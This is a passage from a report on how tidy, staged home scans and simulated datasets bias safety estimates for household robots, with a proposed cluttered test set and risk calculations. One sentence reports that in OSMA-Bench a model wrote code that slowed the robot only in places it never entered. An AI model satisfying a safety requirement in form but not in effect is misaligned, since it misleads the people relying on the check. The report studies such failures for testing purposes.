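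Over the 20 tasks selected for this analysis, the adjustment lowered scores less than in that example. The winner's average fell from 0.256 to 0.239 and the runner-up's from 0.192 to 0.173. Most of the damage doesn't show in these averages, because a goal that the robot failed to achieve already scores 0. If the robot drops a plate and never puts it in the cupboard, dropping it doesn't lower the score any further.

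Direct counts are more informative. The winner averaged 0.53 mishandlings per attempt of objects it was supposed to move, and 0.35 disturbances of other objects involved in the task. These counts may rise as robots improve, since many attempts ended before the robot touched anything fragile.

A second version of the score adds the goal of keeping each supporting object, such as a chopping board, in place. In the cabbage-cooking task, the winner achieved none of the original goals and still scored 0.389, mainly for objects it had left alone. A robot that never moved would do well on that part of the score. The Interactive Navigation Score has the same weakness.

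The study also gives a reason to be cautious when comparing a few home trials. When the team reran the winning system with the same settings, its score on three of the 50 tasks differed from the posted result by more than 27%. Small changes in how the simulator drew light and shadow may have caused the difference. The light in a real living room changes more than that between morning and afternoon, so chance can strongly affect the results of ten attempts per task in one home.

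| Trial | Who provided the home | How the team prepared it | Did unsafe contact affect the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK-Robot | Friends and colleagues of the team | Left it as found, then cleaned up twice | Only if it made the task fail |
| π0.5 | Not described | Set out the objects for each task | Only if it made the task fail |
| BEHAVIOR-1K study | Simulated | Placed the task's objects in varying positions | Yes, for objects involved in the task |

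### Robots that stay for weeks

OK-Robot usually completed its first task within ten minutes of arriving, and the π0.5 trials also used short episodes. A robot kept in a home has to work in the same rooms as they change, such as after a delivery, a visit from grandchildren or a week of illness.

In *Hobbit*, Bajones, Fischinger and colleagues (2018) describe trials of Hobbit, a wheeled care robot with an arm, in the homes of 18 people aged 75 and over in Austria, Greece and Sweden. The robots operated for 371 days in total, or about three weeks per home. One of Hobbit's jobs was to pick things up from the floor, partly to prevent falls, so floor clutter was both an obstacle for the robot and a reason to have it.

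Bajones and colleagues concluded that researchers have to go into users' homes to discover certain problems, such as residents misunderstanding what the robot is doing. Their trials can't isolate the effect of clutter, because the 18 homes, spread across three countries, differed in many other ways. Installers may also need to remove a rug or move a table to protect an older resident, which makes a home trial less realistic.

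### Residents who tidy for the robot

Robot vacuums have been in ordinary homes for much longer than care robots, and their owners' behavior is the strongest objection to the claim that tidy scans mislead. Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007) found in *"My Roomba Is Rambo"* that owners of the Roomba, an early robot vacuum, put effort into fitting it into their homes. An owner whose vacuum jams on a phone cable has a good reason to pick up the cable before the next run. If enough owners do this, the floors robots work on may come to look like the floors in the scans.

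The objection is persuasive for a vacuum, which runs when the owner chooses, works only on the floor, and usually fails in minor, obvious ways. If a sock gets caught in the brush, the machine stops, and the owner learns to pick up socks. If an able-bodied owner clears the floor before every run, a safety test on a bare floor may be fairly realistic.

The habit of clearing the floor for a robot vacuum could make a tidy scan a better test of how a robot drives but a worse test of how it uses an arm. People often move the clutter from the floor to the bed, the sofa or the kitchen table. The floor then looks more like the one in a scan, but the other surfaces look less like it, because someone preparing a home for a photographer has to clear both.

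The objection that owners can tidy first gets weaker the more useful a robot is at tidying. A robot that collects laundry from the floor, for example, can't require a floor without laundry.

Not every owner can tidy. An older person who has had a fall may find it painful, dangerous or impossible to bend to unplug a cable or to lift a box, and may want a robot for that reason. Someone with poor eyesight may not see the cable. People with hoarding disorder may be physically able to clear a path but find it very distressing to part with what is in it. A relative or carer can do some of the tidying, but only when they visit.

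Owners who have adapted their homes may also be unrepresentative of other households. People whose homes suit a robot vacuum are more likely to buy one and keep using it. A study of current owners leaves out households that gave up because the robot kept getting tangled in cables, even though a new robot would have trouble in homes like theirs.

Even a careful owner can't keep a floor clear all the time. If a robot runs once a day and its owner clears the floor before 95% of its runs, it will still run on an uncleared floor about 18 times a year. For 100,000 such robots, that makes about 1.8 million runs a year. A robot that fetches a glass of water at three in the morning, or comes when somebody has fallen, can't wait for the owner to clear the floor.

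## Ways to build cluttered test homes

Developers need cluttered test homes if their robots will work around objects left on the floor. They can rebuild scanned rooms out of separate objects, design or generate rooms on a computer, or scan homes before anybody tidies them, and each method restores different features that tidy scans lack.

| Method | What it restores | What it still omits |
|---|---|---|
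| Rebuilding a scan from separate objects | Things a robot can push, lift or knock over, roughly where the camera found them | Whatever the owner put away, and whatever the scan missed |
| Designing or generating rooms | Complete shapes, in any number | Evidence that people leave things in those places |
| Scanning occupied homes as they are | Belongings where the residents left them | Weight, movement and wetness, and the homes of people who refuse |

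### Rebuilding a scan from separate objects

*METASCENES* (2025) describes a way to separate a scanned cup from the table it is fused to. The team took 706 rooms from ScanNet, an older collection of room scans, and rebuilt each of them in five steps:

1. Software estimates the floor plan and walls from the scan.
2. For each scanned object, it picks the image with the clearest view, and a vision-language model, GPT-4V, describes the object's colour, texture and material.
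3. Other programs find or generate ten 3D models that could replace the object.
4. A person chooses the closest match, ranks the runners-up, and corrects the position, size and angle. This takes about two minutes per object.
5. An optimiser moves objects that overlap or float, and AI models estimate each object's weight and friction.

The replicas contain 15,366 objects, or about 22 per room. The barest of the Los Angeles family homes had roughly 80 visible objects per main room. The counting rules differ, and some ScanNet rooms aren't in homes, but the replicas are probably much emptier than a typical family living room.

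Floor clutter gets less attention than surface clutter in this process. To find small objects, the team listed furniture such as tables and shelves, then asked GPT-4V what was on each piece, telling it to leave out anything merely nearby. A toy under a table is therefore in the replica only if an earlier step had identified it.

The fifth step may tidy the room a little. The optimiser draws a box around each object and moves the objects to reduce the overlap between boxes. It preserves relations such as a cup standing on a table, but a jumper that trails over a school bag could end up beside the bag.

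The estimated weights also need checking before anyone uses the rooms to study collisions. In one example in the paper, a blanket weighs 10 kg. The instructions to the model set a minimum of 100 g for small objects, though a sock or a phone cable usually weighs less. If a simulated object is several times too heavy, a robot that brushes against it will disturb it less than it would the real one.

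### What training in rebuilt rooms achieved

MetaScenes tested whether the replicas help by training SPOC, a navigation system, to copy shortest paths to named objects. One version trained in the replicas, one in ProcTHOR's computer-generated houses, and one in both.

| Test rooms | Trained in ProcTHOR | Trained in MetaScenes | Trained in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas used in training | 52.4% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
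| Replicas not used in training | 51.2% | 52.6% | 51.4% |
| Ten rooms from another collection, ScanNet++ | 45.3% | 50.7% | 46.7% |

The figures are success rates. The gain in unfamiliar replicas is only 1.4 percentage points. The 5.3-point gain in ScanNet++ is more interesting because those rooms come from a different collection, but the evidence for it is thin. The three percentages match 68, 76 and 70 successes in 150 runs. If there were 150 runs, the gain is eight successes, which could easily be chance. In a comparison with HSSD, a set of designer-made houses, training in MetaScenes led to 32 successes in 100 runs and training in HSSD led to 27.

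None of these results includes a collision rate. The team also ran its system on a physical vehicle, which reached the targets shown. A conventional planner steered the vehicle between successive points and was responsible for avoiding obstacles, so the demonstration doesn't show that the system learned from the replicas how to avoid them.

Kim, Min and colleagues made whole homes interactive instead of single rooms. For *ReALFRED* (2024), they scanned homes outside the United States with the same type of scanner used for Matterport3D, and made extra scans where furniture hid part of the room. According to their supplement, designers then cut objects out of the scans by hand, and workers repaired the mesh by filling gaps and smoothing uneven surfaces. The smoothing might also flatten a curled rug edge.

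In the 150 homes, seven existing systems attempted household tasks such as putting a heated egg on a coffee table. All did worse than they had in ALFRED, an earlier benchmark set in single synthetic rooms. The best completed 27% of tasks in homes it had trained in and 3.5% in new ones. People who controlled the simulated robot with a keyboard and mouse completed 85%.

Kim and colleagues attribute these failures to distance and doorways. The best system completed 5.5% of tasks in homes with up to about 30 m² of navigable floor and 1.8% in larger ones. When they mapped its collisions in two large homes, most were with the walls beside doors. They did not vary the amount of clutter, so they could not measure its effect.

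But one of the failures would probably be worse in a cluttered home. Some systems treat obstacles as larger than they are to keep a safe distance, which can close a narrow doorway on the robot's map. A robot that adds 10 cm to each side of a 60 cm path between boxes has 40 cm left, and may treat the path as blocked. That is safer than squeezing through, but it could prevent a care robot from leaving the bedroom to do its work.

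### Designed houses and the clutter score

Designers can avoid the gaps in a scan by building every object from scratch. *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)* (Khanna, Mao and colleagues) presents 211 such houses with 18,656 object models. Estate agents created most of the layouts by copying real houses in an online design program. This may bring back the bias of property photographs, because an agent who draws a house for a client has no obvious reason to add a phone cable.

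Khanna and colleagues compared their houses with other datasets using the HM3D paper's clutter score, which measures how much surface lies near the robot's routes. The column for objects per square metre shows the number of objects divided by the navigable area.

| Dataset | Type | Navigable area per scene | Objects per scene | Objects per m² | Clutter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTHOR | Designed single rooms | 17 m² | 46 | 2.7 | 9.6 |
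| HSSD | Designed houses | 252 m² | 330 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| RoboTHOR | Designed apartments | 26 m² | 38 | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| ProcTHOR | Generated houses | 67 m² | 75 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| ReplicaCAD | Designed apartments | 50 m² | 26 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| Gibson (35 buildings) | Scans | 139 m² | 69 | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| HM3D (labelled part) | Scans | 114 m² | 328 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Matterport3D | Scans | 328 m² | 565 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

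HSSD's clutter score is nearly 50% higher than HM3D's, but HSSD has fewer than half as many objects per square metre. Every designed or generated dataset scores higher than every scanned one, probably in part because digital furniture includes surfaces that a camera misses.

Scores from different papers shouldn't be ranked together either. RoboTHOR scores 5.8 in this table, 8.1 in the ReALFRED paper and 8.2 in the HM3D paper. The ReALFRED homes also score 8.1, about twice HM3D's score in this table, but that is weak evidence of how messy they are.

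### 122 houses against 10,000

ProcTHOR's software can generate almost unlimited numbers of houses, and that quantity might make up for their lack of realism. Khanna and colleagues checked this by training simulated robots to find a bed, chair, sofa, television, plant or toilet, then testing them in scans of real buildings. The figures are average success rates from three training runs.

| Training scenes | Success in HM3D | Success in Matterport3D |
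|---|---|---|
| 122 ProcTHOR houses | 9.3% | 5.5% |
| 10,000 ProcTHOR houses | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| 122 HSSD houses | 19.2% | 14.4% |
| 56 Matterport3D scans | 32.0% | 32.1% |
| 145 HM3D scans | 48.1% | 30.8% |

(One passage of the paper gives 12.6% instead of 14.4% for HSSD in Matterport3D.)

Using 82 times as many ProcTHOR houses added about 3 percentage points in HM3D, while replacing the original ProcTHOR houses with an equal number of HSSD houses added about 10. Using more realistic houses therefore helped more than adding houses of the same kind.

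After further training in HM3D, the robots from HSSD and from ProcTHOR both succeeded about 48% of the time, so a developer with enough real scans would gain little from HSSD's better designed houses. The size of HSSD's advantage also depends on the training settings. With different settings, a 2023 preprint of the same study found a lead of only 19% to 17% over 10,000 ProcTHOR houses.

The experiment also does not show that clutter made the difference. Khanna and colleagues chose the 122 ProcTHOR houses to match HSSD's in navigable area, but the HSSD houses still looked more like photographs and had more varied furniture and more realistic combinations of objects. To compare the combinations, the team checked which of 28 kinds of object occurred within a metre of each other. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with HM3D, HSSD scored 0.40 and ProcTHOR 0.14. The 28 kinds include shoes and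 bins, but no toys, bags or cables. For the navigation tests, the team also removed people, animals and interior doors from HSSD.

The results didn't include contact. When the team sorted 100 failures of an HSSD-trained robot by cause, no category covered collisions, and the largest group (33) came from not exploring enough of the building. One example involved a loose object, a green toy that the robot stopped in front of while looking for a plant.

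### Adding small objects by the thousand

Newer datasets are meant to include the small items that earlier ones lacked. *InternScenes* (Zhong et al., 2025) combines real scans, designers' rooms and generated rooms into about 40,000 scenes with 1.96 million objects, an average of 49 per scene. Zhong and colleagues criticise existing datasets for "sanitized layouts lacking small items", a complaint similar to the one about Matterport3D. They report that the fuller layouts create new difficulties for navigation and for software that generates rooms.

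Adding more objects doesn't by itself make the clutter realistic. Software trained on tidy rooms may put twenty mugs on a shelf and none on the floor by the bed. It can also place objects so that they overlap. MetaScenes trained three existing programs to arrange small objects on furniture, and even the best produced overlaps in 45% of its arrangements.

Generated rooms are still the best choice for some experiments. A developer can put a bag in a hallway, move it 10 cm at a time and find the gap at which the robot starts to hit it. No household would tolerate several hundred repetitions of that test. The RoboPRO results also suggest that even artificial clutter is useful in training. However, tests in generated rooms don't measure how often a robot will meet a bag in a real home.

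### Scanning homes as they are

Only recordings of occupied homes can answer the second question, and much depends on how researchers get access to those homes. For ScanNet, Dai, Chang and colleagues (2017) developed an app that people could use without training on a tablet with a depth sensor. Baruch, Chen and colleagues (2021), at Apple, also used tablets for ARKitScenes, a collection of scans from homes outside the United States. Someone holding a tablet can record the space behind a sofa or under a table, which is hidden from a camera on a tall tripod.

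Neither collection was made to sell property, so households had one less reason to stage their rooms. They may still have cleared the floor out of politeness before a visitor came with a camera, and neither dataset labels whether a home was tidied for its scan. Kim and colleagues also don't report what the residents of the ReALFRED homes did before the scanner arrived.

Video researchers can reduce preparation by filming people's daily routines. For *EPIC-KITCHENS* (2018), Damen, Doughty and colleagues gave 32 people a head-mounted camera and asked them to switch it on whenever they entered their own kitchen, over several days. Few people would clear the worktop before every visit. Participants had to be alone and remove portraits, mirrors and other things that could identify them, but these changes are much smaller than those on a photographer's checklist and leave most of the surface clutter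 in place. However, the recordings show kitchens from the wearer's height and are not 3D models in which a robot can drive.

The digital replicas of lived-in homes in *LIVIN* are closer to what a safety tester needs. But they don't replace a representative sample of the households that will own the robot, because people who let researchers copy their homes in detail are probably less embarrassed by them than the average resident.

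### What a messy scan reveals

Tidying a home before a scan protects the residents' privacy as well as the home's appearance. The features that make a scan useful for safety testing are often the ones residents would least like strangers to see. A room that shows only a sofa and a table when cleared might, on an ordinary day, also show a box of antidepressants, a letter from a debt collector, a child's name on a school bag, or a mattress on the living room floor because the family has too few bedrooms.

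In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported on images that test versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 had taken inside homes. One showed a woman on a toilet and another a child's face. iRobot had sent the recordings to Scale AI, a company that organises the labelling of training data, and workers in Venezuela had posted some of the images in private online groups. iRobot said the people in these homes had agreed in writing to the recording and were responsible for removing anything sensitive, including children, from the rooms where the robot worked.

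Consent didn't prevent the leak, since more people handled the images than a resident was likely to expect when signing. The instruction to remove sensitive things also makes the images less realistic for research, because households hide medicines, paperwork and children's belongings that are part of their normal clutter.

Several measures would reduce the risk without asking residents to tidy:

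- Every adult in the household gives consent, after seeing an example of a finished scan and a list of the organisations that will handle the images. A parent's consent isn't enough if a teenager objects to a scan of their bedroom.
- Residents look through the images before the team leaves, and can delete any of them without giving a reason.
- The team removes faces, screens and readable text on its own computers, before any outside worker or commercial AI model receives the images.
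- The public version contains replacement objects instead of photographs. A plain box of the same size can stand in for a box of tablets, so the robot can still knock it over but nobody can read the label.
- Researchers who need the original images work with them on a secure computer and can't download copies.

The fourth measure would use the MetaScenes method to protect privacy. The method would need changes first, because the team sent images of the rooms to GPT-4V, and residents might not accept that.

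Even then, a hospital bed is recognisable by its shape, and a neighbour might recognise the floor plan. Deletion can also bias the data if residents mostly delete images of their messiest rooms. The team should therefore record how many images residents removed and from which kinds of room, but not what the images showed.

### A proposed test set

Below is a proposed design for a cluttered test set, with numbers meant as starting points. It combines existing methods with steps that nobody appears to have carried out together.

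The test set would contain 60 homes, 12 from each of five groups: families with young children, younger adults without children, people over 75 who live independently, people with poor eyesight or limited mobility, and people with hoarding disorder. The team would recruit through schools, housing associations and support services, because roboticists' friends are unlikely to include people from all five groups.

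Twelve homes per group is enough to find common problems but not to rule out rare ones. If a robot has no serious failure in 12 randomly chosen homes, the share of homes with such a failure could still be as high as 22% (the value of p at which (1 − p)¹² = 0.05). With 60 homes from a single population, the limit would be about 5%.

One way to build cluttered test homes is to scan occupied homes that residents haven't tidied for the visit. Residents would agree to a visit within a two-week period and get a short reminder on the day, asking them not to tidy. They would then tell the team about anything they had moved anyway. The team would scan from the usual height and again from about 30 cm above the floor, and use a handheld scanner under tables and beds.

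Willing residents would then tidy as they normally do for guests, and the team would scan the home again. The two scans would have the same walls, furniture and room sizes, so a difference in collision rate would come from the belongings. The team would not ask people with hoarding disorder to tidy.

**Grading the clutter.** Floors and surfaces would get separate grades, since a robot vacuum and a robot arm have different problems.

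| Grade | Floor clutter | Surface clutter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No loose objects on any route | No loose objects except those in the task |
| 1 | Loose objects, but every route is at least 90 cm wide | Objects stand apart, with space for a gripper around each |
| 2 | The narrowest route is 60 to 90 cm wide | The arm has to reach past or over other objects |
| 3 | The narrowest route is under 60 cm wide or blocked | Objects lean on, cover or tangle with one another |

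A single cable across a wide hallway would give a floor grade of 1, which understates the danger, so the team would count cables, loose rug edges and spills separately. Two people would grade each home independently, because trained assessors may disagree even about whether a floor has loose cords.

**Adding what a scan can't capture.** Where a cable appears as a dark line in a scan, an annotator could trace the line and replace it with a simulated cable made of short connected links, attached to the socket at one end and a lamp that can fall at the other. The simulator can then show whether the lamp falls if a wheel catches the cable.

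A spill could be a patch of floor with less friction. For a robot that brakes with its wheels locked, the stopping distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed, μ the friction between wheel and floor, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². At 0.5 m/s, a robot stops in about 2 cm on a dry floor with μ = 0.6 and about 6 cm on a wet one with μ = 0.2. Four extra centimetres matter near a staircase, but elsewhere the wet trail behind the wheels may be the greater hazard because a person can slip on it. The simulator should record the trail too.

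The navigation mesh also needs new settings, because with the usual 20 cm step limit the robot would treat most of the added objects as floor.

**Checking against real homes.** Within a day or two of the scan, before the belongings had moved much, the team would have a physical robot repeat the simulated routes in ten of the homes. A person would be ready to stop the robot, and plastic copies would replace anything fragile. Suppose the robot hits something on 40 of 200 routes, and the simulator predicted 30 of those collisions. If most of the ten missed collisions involved cables, the simulated results for cables shouldn't count as safety evidence until the cable model improves. The team should also count predicted collisions that never happened, because a simulator that predicts a collision on every route would miss none.

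| Part of the design | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Tools for importing a home scan into Habitat, and replicas of some lived-in homes | A sample by resident group, with paired scans before and after tidying |
| Movable objects | The methods behind MetaScenes and ReALFRED | Checked weights, and a dedicated search for objects on the floor |
| Grading | The Clutter Image Rating for whole rooms | Separate floor and surface grades tied to route width and reach |
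| Cables and liquids | Physics software that can simulate flexible objects and slippery floors | Cables and spills where residents actually had them |
| Real-world check | Home trials, and matched runs in a simulator and a scanned laboratory by Kadian and colleagues | Matched runs in cluttered, occupied homes |

The movable objects would probably take the most work. At MetaScenes' rate of two minutes per object, an annotator would need about 11 hours for the main rooms of one of the barer Los Angeles homes, which had 322 visible objects, and about 48 hours for one of the fuller homes, which had 1,448. Sixty of the fuller homes would take almost 2,900 hours. The team could reduce this by leaving books on high shelves as part of the scan and separating only the objects the robot could touch, snag or bring down.

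## How tidy test homes bias a safety estimate

A plain average of results from the proposed cluttered test set of 60 homes would not be a safety figure for all households. A fifth of those homes belong to people with hoarding disorder, compared with a few percent of homes in general, so the average would probably make a robot look more dangerous than it is for most owners. A set of tidy homes would probably make it look safer than it is. To correct for either bias, the tester needs to know how common each kind of home is, as well as how the robot behaves in it.

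A short formula combines the two:

R = Σ wₖ × rₖ

R is the population risk, the harm rate across all the homes where the robot will work. Each k is a level of clutter, wₖ is the share of homes at that level, and rₖ is the robot's harm rate there. The shares add up to 1. If the harm rate is per run, the shares should be of runs instead of homes, because a robot may run three times a day in a family house and once a week in a tidy flat. One home can also count towards several levels, for example if its floor is clear on Monday and covered in toys by Saturday.

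An estimate of R can be wrong because the tester uses the wrong shares, never tests some levels of clutter, or doesn't score some harms.

### Wrong shares

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for any product. In RoboPRO, the model π0.5 had an unsafe contact in 12% of runs in clean scenes and 32% in cluttered ones. Suppose 30% of a robot's use is in clutter:

R = 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.18

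A developer who reported only the clean figure, 0.12, would understate the combined rate, 0.18, by a third. The 30% is invented, and RoboPRO also counts harmless nudges, so 0.18 is not a rate of injury or breakage.

The table repeats the calculation for other shares and adds X-VLA, another model that Li and colleagues tested.

| Share of use in clutter | π0.5 collision rate | X-VLA collision rate |
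|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 0.32 | 0.39 |

X-VLA collides less often than π0.5 if less than 30% of use is in clutter, and more often above that. A buyer choosing between them by collision rate would need to know how often their own home is cluttered.

A developer who has tested both conditions can correct the shares with arithmetic alone, a method statisticians call reweighting. Suppose 90 of 100 test runs were in clean scenes and 10 in clutter, and the plain average is 0.14. Giving the cluttered runs a weight of 30% instead of 10% raises the average to 0.18.

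But reweighting doesn't make the evidence more precise. Ten runs at a collision rate of 32% produce about three collisions, a result compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The correct shares are also uncertain, because object counts from 32 Los Angeles families and estimates of how many people have hoarding disorder don't show what share of robot use takes place at each level of floor clutter. Until somebody measures that, a developer should give results for a range of shares, as the table does.

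### Levels nobody tested

Suppose a robot completes 100 independent trials in tidy homes without a failure. By the same calculation as for the proposed test set, the approximate 95% upper bound on its failure rate in tidy homes is 3%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Even that is modest assurance, because a robot that ran once a day and failed in 3% of runs would fail about 11 times a year.

Now suppose 10% of homes are of a kind the developer never tested, such as homes with paths less than 60 cm wide. Nothing in the data limits the failure rate there, so the bound has to allow for 100%:

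0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.127

The bound for all homes is about 12.7%, more than four times the bound for tidy ones. This is a worst case, not a prediction, but more trials in tidy homes would barely lower it. A thousand such trials without a failure would reduce the tidy bound to 0.3% but the overall bound only to 10.3%. If the homes were instead drawn at random from the whole population, 100 trials without a failure would give an overall bound of 3%.

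The trials must also be independent. If a robot that fails in a home tends to fail there again, ten runs in each of ten homes provide evidence closer to that of ten independent trials than 100. The bound for ten trials is 26%.

Reweighting can't account for an untested level of clutter because there is no result to give more weight to. A developer could extrapolate from the tested levels, but harm may not rise linearly with clutter. In RoboPRO, most of the extra collisions appeared by six distractors, so a line through the results for zero and six would greatly overstate the rate at 15. In a hallway, extrapolation can instead understate the harm. A robot 50 cm wide might pass safely through gaps of 80, 70 and 60 cm and then get stuck in one of 49 cm.

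### Harms nobody scored

A harm rate includes only the harms that the test counts. Suppose the robot in the first illustration also drags a cable into a walkway in 1% of runs in clean rooms and 10% of runs in cluttered ones, always in runs without a recorded collision. If the test doesn't count this harm, the reweighted rate is still 0.18, while the true rate is about 0.22.

Testing in more homes wouldn't correct this, because the test would count each new run with a dragged cable as harmless. The developer has to change the scoring, for instance by comparing photographs of the floor before and after each run, and could rescore earlier runs only if somebody had kept recordings that show the cables.

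### Whether tidy scenes make robots look safer

With two levels of clutter, the gap between the population risk and the tidy result is

R − r(tidy) = w(cluttered) × [r(cluttered) − r(tidy)]

In the RoboPRO illustration, this is 0.3 × 0.20, or 0.06. Tidy scenes therefore make a robot look safer only if it is sometimes used in clutter and does more harm there. The claim also depends on how people score and use the test.

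*The test homes are tidier than the homes where the robot will work.* Remarks by early users of Matterport3D support this for that dataset. Nobody appears to have measured the difference for HM3D. Owners who clear the floor for a robot vacuum reduce the difference, at least on the floor and on the days they clear it.

*The robot does more harm in clutter.* The evidence is strongest for robot arms, since all three models in RoboPRO collided much more often when distractors were present. The evidence is weaker for robots that drive. Blocking a route in Room-to-Room clearly lowered success, but those robots couldn't touch anything.

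A tidy test home can bias a safety estimate only if the score records harm. If a test measures only success, a tidy room can make the robot look more competent than it is, but the result contains no information about contact in any room. Treating success as safety would be the same mistake in a perfectly representative home.

The collision rate of 12% is a fair estimate of how often π0.5 collides in RoboPRO's clean scenes. It becomes biased only when somebody also applies it to cluttered scenes or homes. A manufacturer that tells buyers to clear the floor, and claims safety only on clear floors, makes a narrower claim that tidy tests can support.

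### When the bias disappears or reverses

Some harms are about as common in clean rooms as in cluttered ones, so a test in clean rooms alone can estimate them well. In RoboPRO, π0.5 pressed hard on fixed furniture in 9% of runs in clean scenes and 8% in cluttered ones. The rates were 7% and 6% for X-VLA, and 12% in both conditions for π0.

The bias could reverse if a robot slows down in clutter. Impact energy depends on the square of speed, so if the robot halves its speed from 0.5 m/s to 0.25 m/s, each impact carries a quarter of the energy, and three times as many contacts would still deliver less energy in total. This could mean fewer bruises, though even a slow contact may knock a vase off the edge of a shelf. Developers can't assume that a robot will slow down, however. In OSMA-Bench, one model wrote programs that reduced speed only in places the robot never entered.

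A very cautious robot might stop at the first box in the most cluttered homes and so have a collision rate of zero there. It would then be safer in those homes than in tidy ones, unless it blocked the only exit when it stopped.

Faults in a scan can also make a tidy home look more dangerous than it is. If the software turns a reflection into a solid surface, or leaves a fragment of mesh floating in a doorway, a simulated robot can collide with something that doesn't exist. The simulator's grid can also widen a real chair leg, causing contacts that wouldn't happen in the real home. If many of the contacts that Pham and colleagues recorded in unmodified Matterport3D buildings were with false or enlarged obstacles, the real buildings would be safer for the robots than the simulated ones. Missing cables and shoes make a home look safer than it is, so the net error could be in either direction.

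Testing in clean scenes can bias models' absolute rates without changing how the models rank. In RoboPRO, the ranking by success stayed the same in clutter, and π0 had a higher collision rate than π0.5 whatever the mix. But a clean test can understate the size of a difference. *MOSAIC* (2026), which describes a system for robot arms in clutter, reports that one change to π0.5 raised success on RoboPRO by 1.0% in clean scenes and 2.7% in cluttered ones. A developer testing only in clean scenes might have dismissed the change as too small to matter.

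### Foreseeable conditions in ISO 13482

ISO 13482, the main international safety standard for personal care robots, is relevant to whether tidy homes are enough for a safety assessment. It covers servant robots that move around a home, as well as machines that carry people or assist their movements. The first edition, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), applies to robots that are properly installed and maintained, and used for their intended purpose "or under conditions which can reasonably be foreseen". It deals mainly with hazards to people, but includes pets and property where appropriate.

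A company that sells its robot to families can easily foresee toys on a living room floor. If it assessed only clear floors, it would struggle to argue that it had covered foreseeable use. This is an interpretation, since the scope of the standard doesn't mention clutter or set a number of test homes. But the scope describes the robots as helping their intended users "irrespective of age or capability", which weakens the argument that owners can always tidy first.

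Severely hoarded homes are a harder case. A company with 100,000 customers can foresee that some will have hoarding disorder. It might reasonably decide that its robot isn't suitable for their homes, but it would then have to tell buyers how to recognise an unsuitable home, for example by giving a minimum path width.

Manufacturers who comply with the standard should identify potential risks and carry out a risk assessment, according to a consumer brochure from BSI, the British standards body. The standard doesn't give them a list of risks that are acceptable in every home. The standard's 2014 edition has sections on hazardous environmental conditions, navigation errors and incorrect autonomous decisions. It also states that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits in collisions existed at the time. Treating a collision rate as an injury rate therefore requires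 further evidence.

The standard is under revision, and the new edition will cover service robots at home and at work. Two definitions in the draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), are relevant to clutter:

- A hazardous obstacle is an object that can cause harm if it comes into contact with the robot.
- A hazardous surface condition is a state of the floor that creates an unacceptable risk, such as one that makes a robot slip or roll over.

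A pet bowl could meet the first definition, and a wet kitchen floor could meet the second. The draft also has sections on sensing objects and the travel surface, but its scope is "limited primarily to human safety" and no longer mentions pets or property. It also excludes cleaning robots covered by certain other standards, so many robot vacuums are probably outside its scope.

The draft's scope also omits the phrase about foreseeable conditions. ISO may not have abandoned the idea, because the draft follows ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery. The final draft reached the formal approval stage on 24 July 2025, according to ISS, the Serbian standards institute. In June 2026, the status page for ISO's *Robotics* still listed it as awaiting approval.

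### A pitcher the robot never touches

A manufacturer could test every condition it foresaw and still miss a dangerous combination of ordinary things. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues argue in their October 2026 position paper, *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, that robots should keep to their safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, even when they can't complete the task. They call this open-world safety. The paper offers thought experiments and a research agenda but no new results.

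In their main example, someone asks a robot to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught on a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. Even if the robot plans an arm movement that avoids every collision, the cord can still pull the pitcher off the table.

The example is especially relevant to scanned homes because photographers' checklists tell owners to hide cords. A tidied scan might include the lamp and pitcher but not the cord, because the owner had put it in a drawer. Even if the scan did include the cord, the scanned cord could not pull anything.

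A test that records only what the arm touches would miss the broken pitcher, but RoboPRO's object rule would detect it because the pitcher moves. However, Li and colleagues don't describe any cords connecting the objects in their scenes. A developer therefore needs both a scene that contains the hazard and a score that records the damage.

Tsai and colleagues propose a paired test that changes only the route of the cord and keeps the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher the same. A robot that moves the lamp in the same way both times has probably missed the connection. If it can't see where the cord goes, it should look from another angle or ask the owner. A robot that leaves the lamp alone because it can't see the cord's route has failed the task but protected the pitcher, an outcome they call safe non-completion. They want tests to distinguish this from unsafe failure and needless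 refusal, whereas an ordinary success rate gives all three the same score.

They also warn that stopping can be dangerous. In an experiment they cite, a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. With a controller that accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. In a cluttered home, a robot may have to start that gentler stop before it can see what is behind a pile of boxes.

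Other hazards depend on what happened earlier. A folded cloth may have wet paint inside because somebody interrupted the robot while it was rinsing the cloth. The room looks the same as one with a clean cloth, so no scan or clutter grade can reveal the difference.

Tsai and colleagues answer the objection that robots will outgrow these problems as they become more capable. They argue that a robot at the limit of its abilities may be unable to deliver a hot drink but still able to put it down safely. This is a good reason to score safety separately from success. But their argument doesn't show how often cords catch on pitchers, so it can't supply a harm rate for the risk formula. Designing a robot for unfamiliar situations also doesn't lower the 12.7% bound in the earlier illustration. Lowering it would take evidence from the untested homes, or a strong reason to believe that the protection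 works there. A developer could gather some evidence by keeping one type of hazard, such as cables, out of training and development and using it only in the final test.

### What a developer should report

Developers can't test every home, but they can describe their test homes well enough for other people to judge which households the results apply to. University of York guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems begins with defining and validating the system's operating conditions, before identifying hazardous scenarios. Developers of household robots should likewise specify the range of homes before testing begins. Otherwise, they could drop a difficult home afterwards and describe the rest as the intended market.

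The technical report ISO/TR 23482-1, a companion to ISO 13482, describes test methods. According to BSI, it includes guidance on test conditions, the selection of test samples and the test report. The table lists suggested details to report about test homes specifically, and its entries are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
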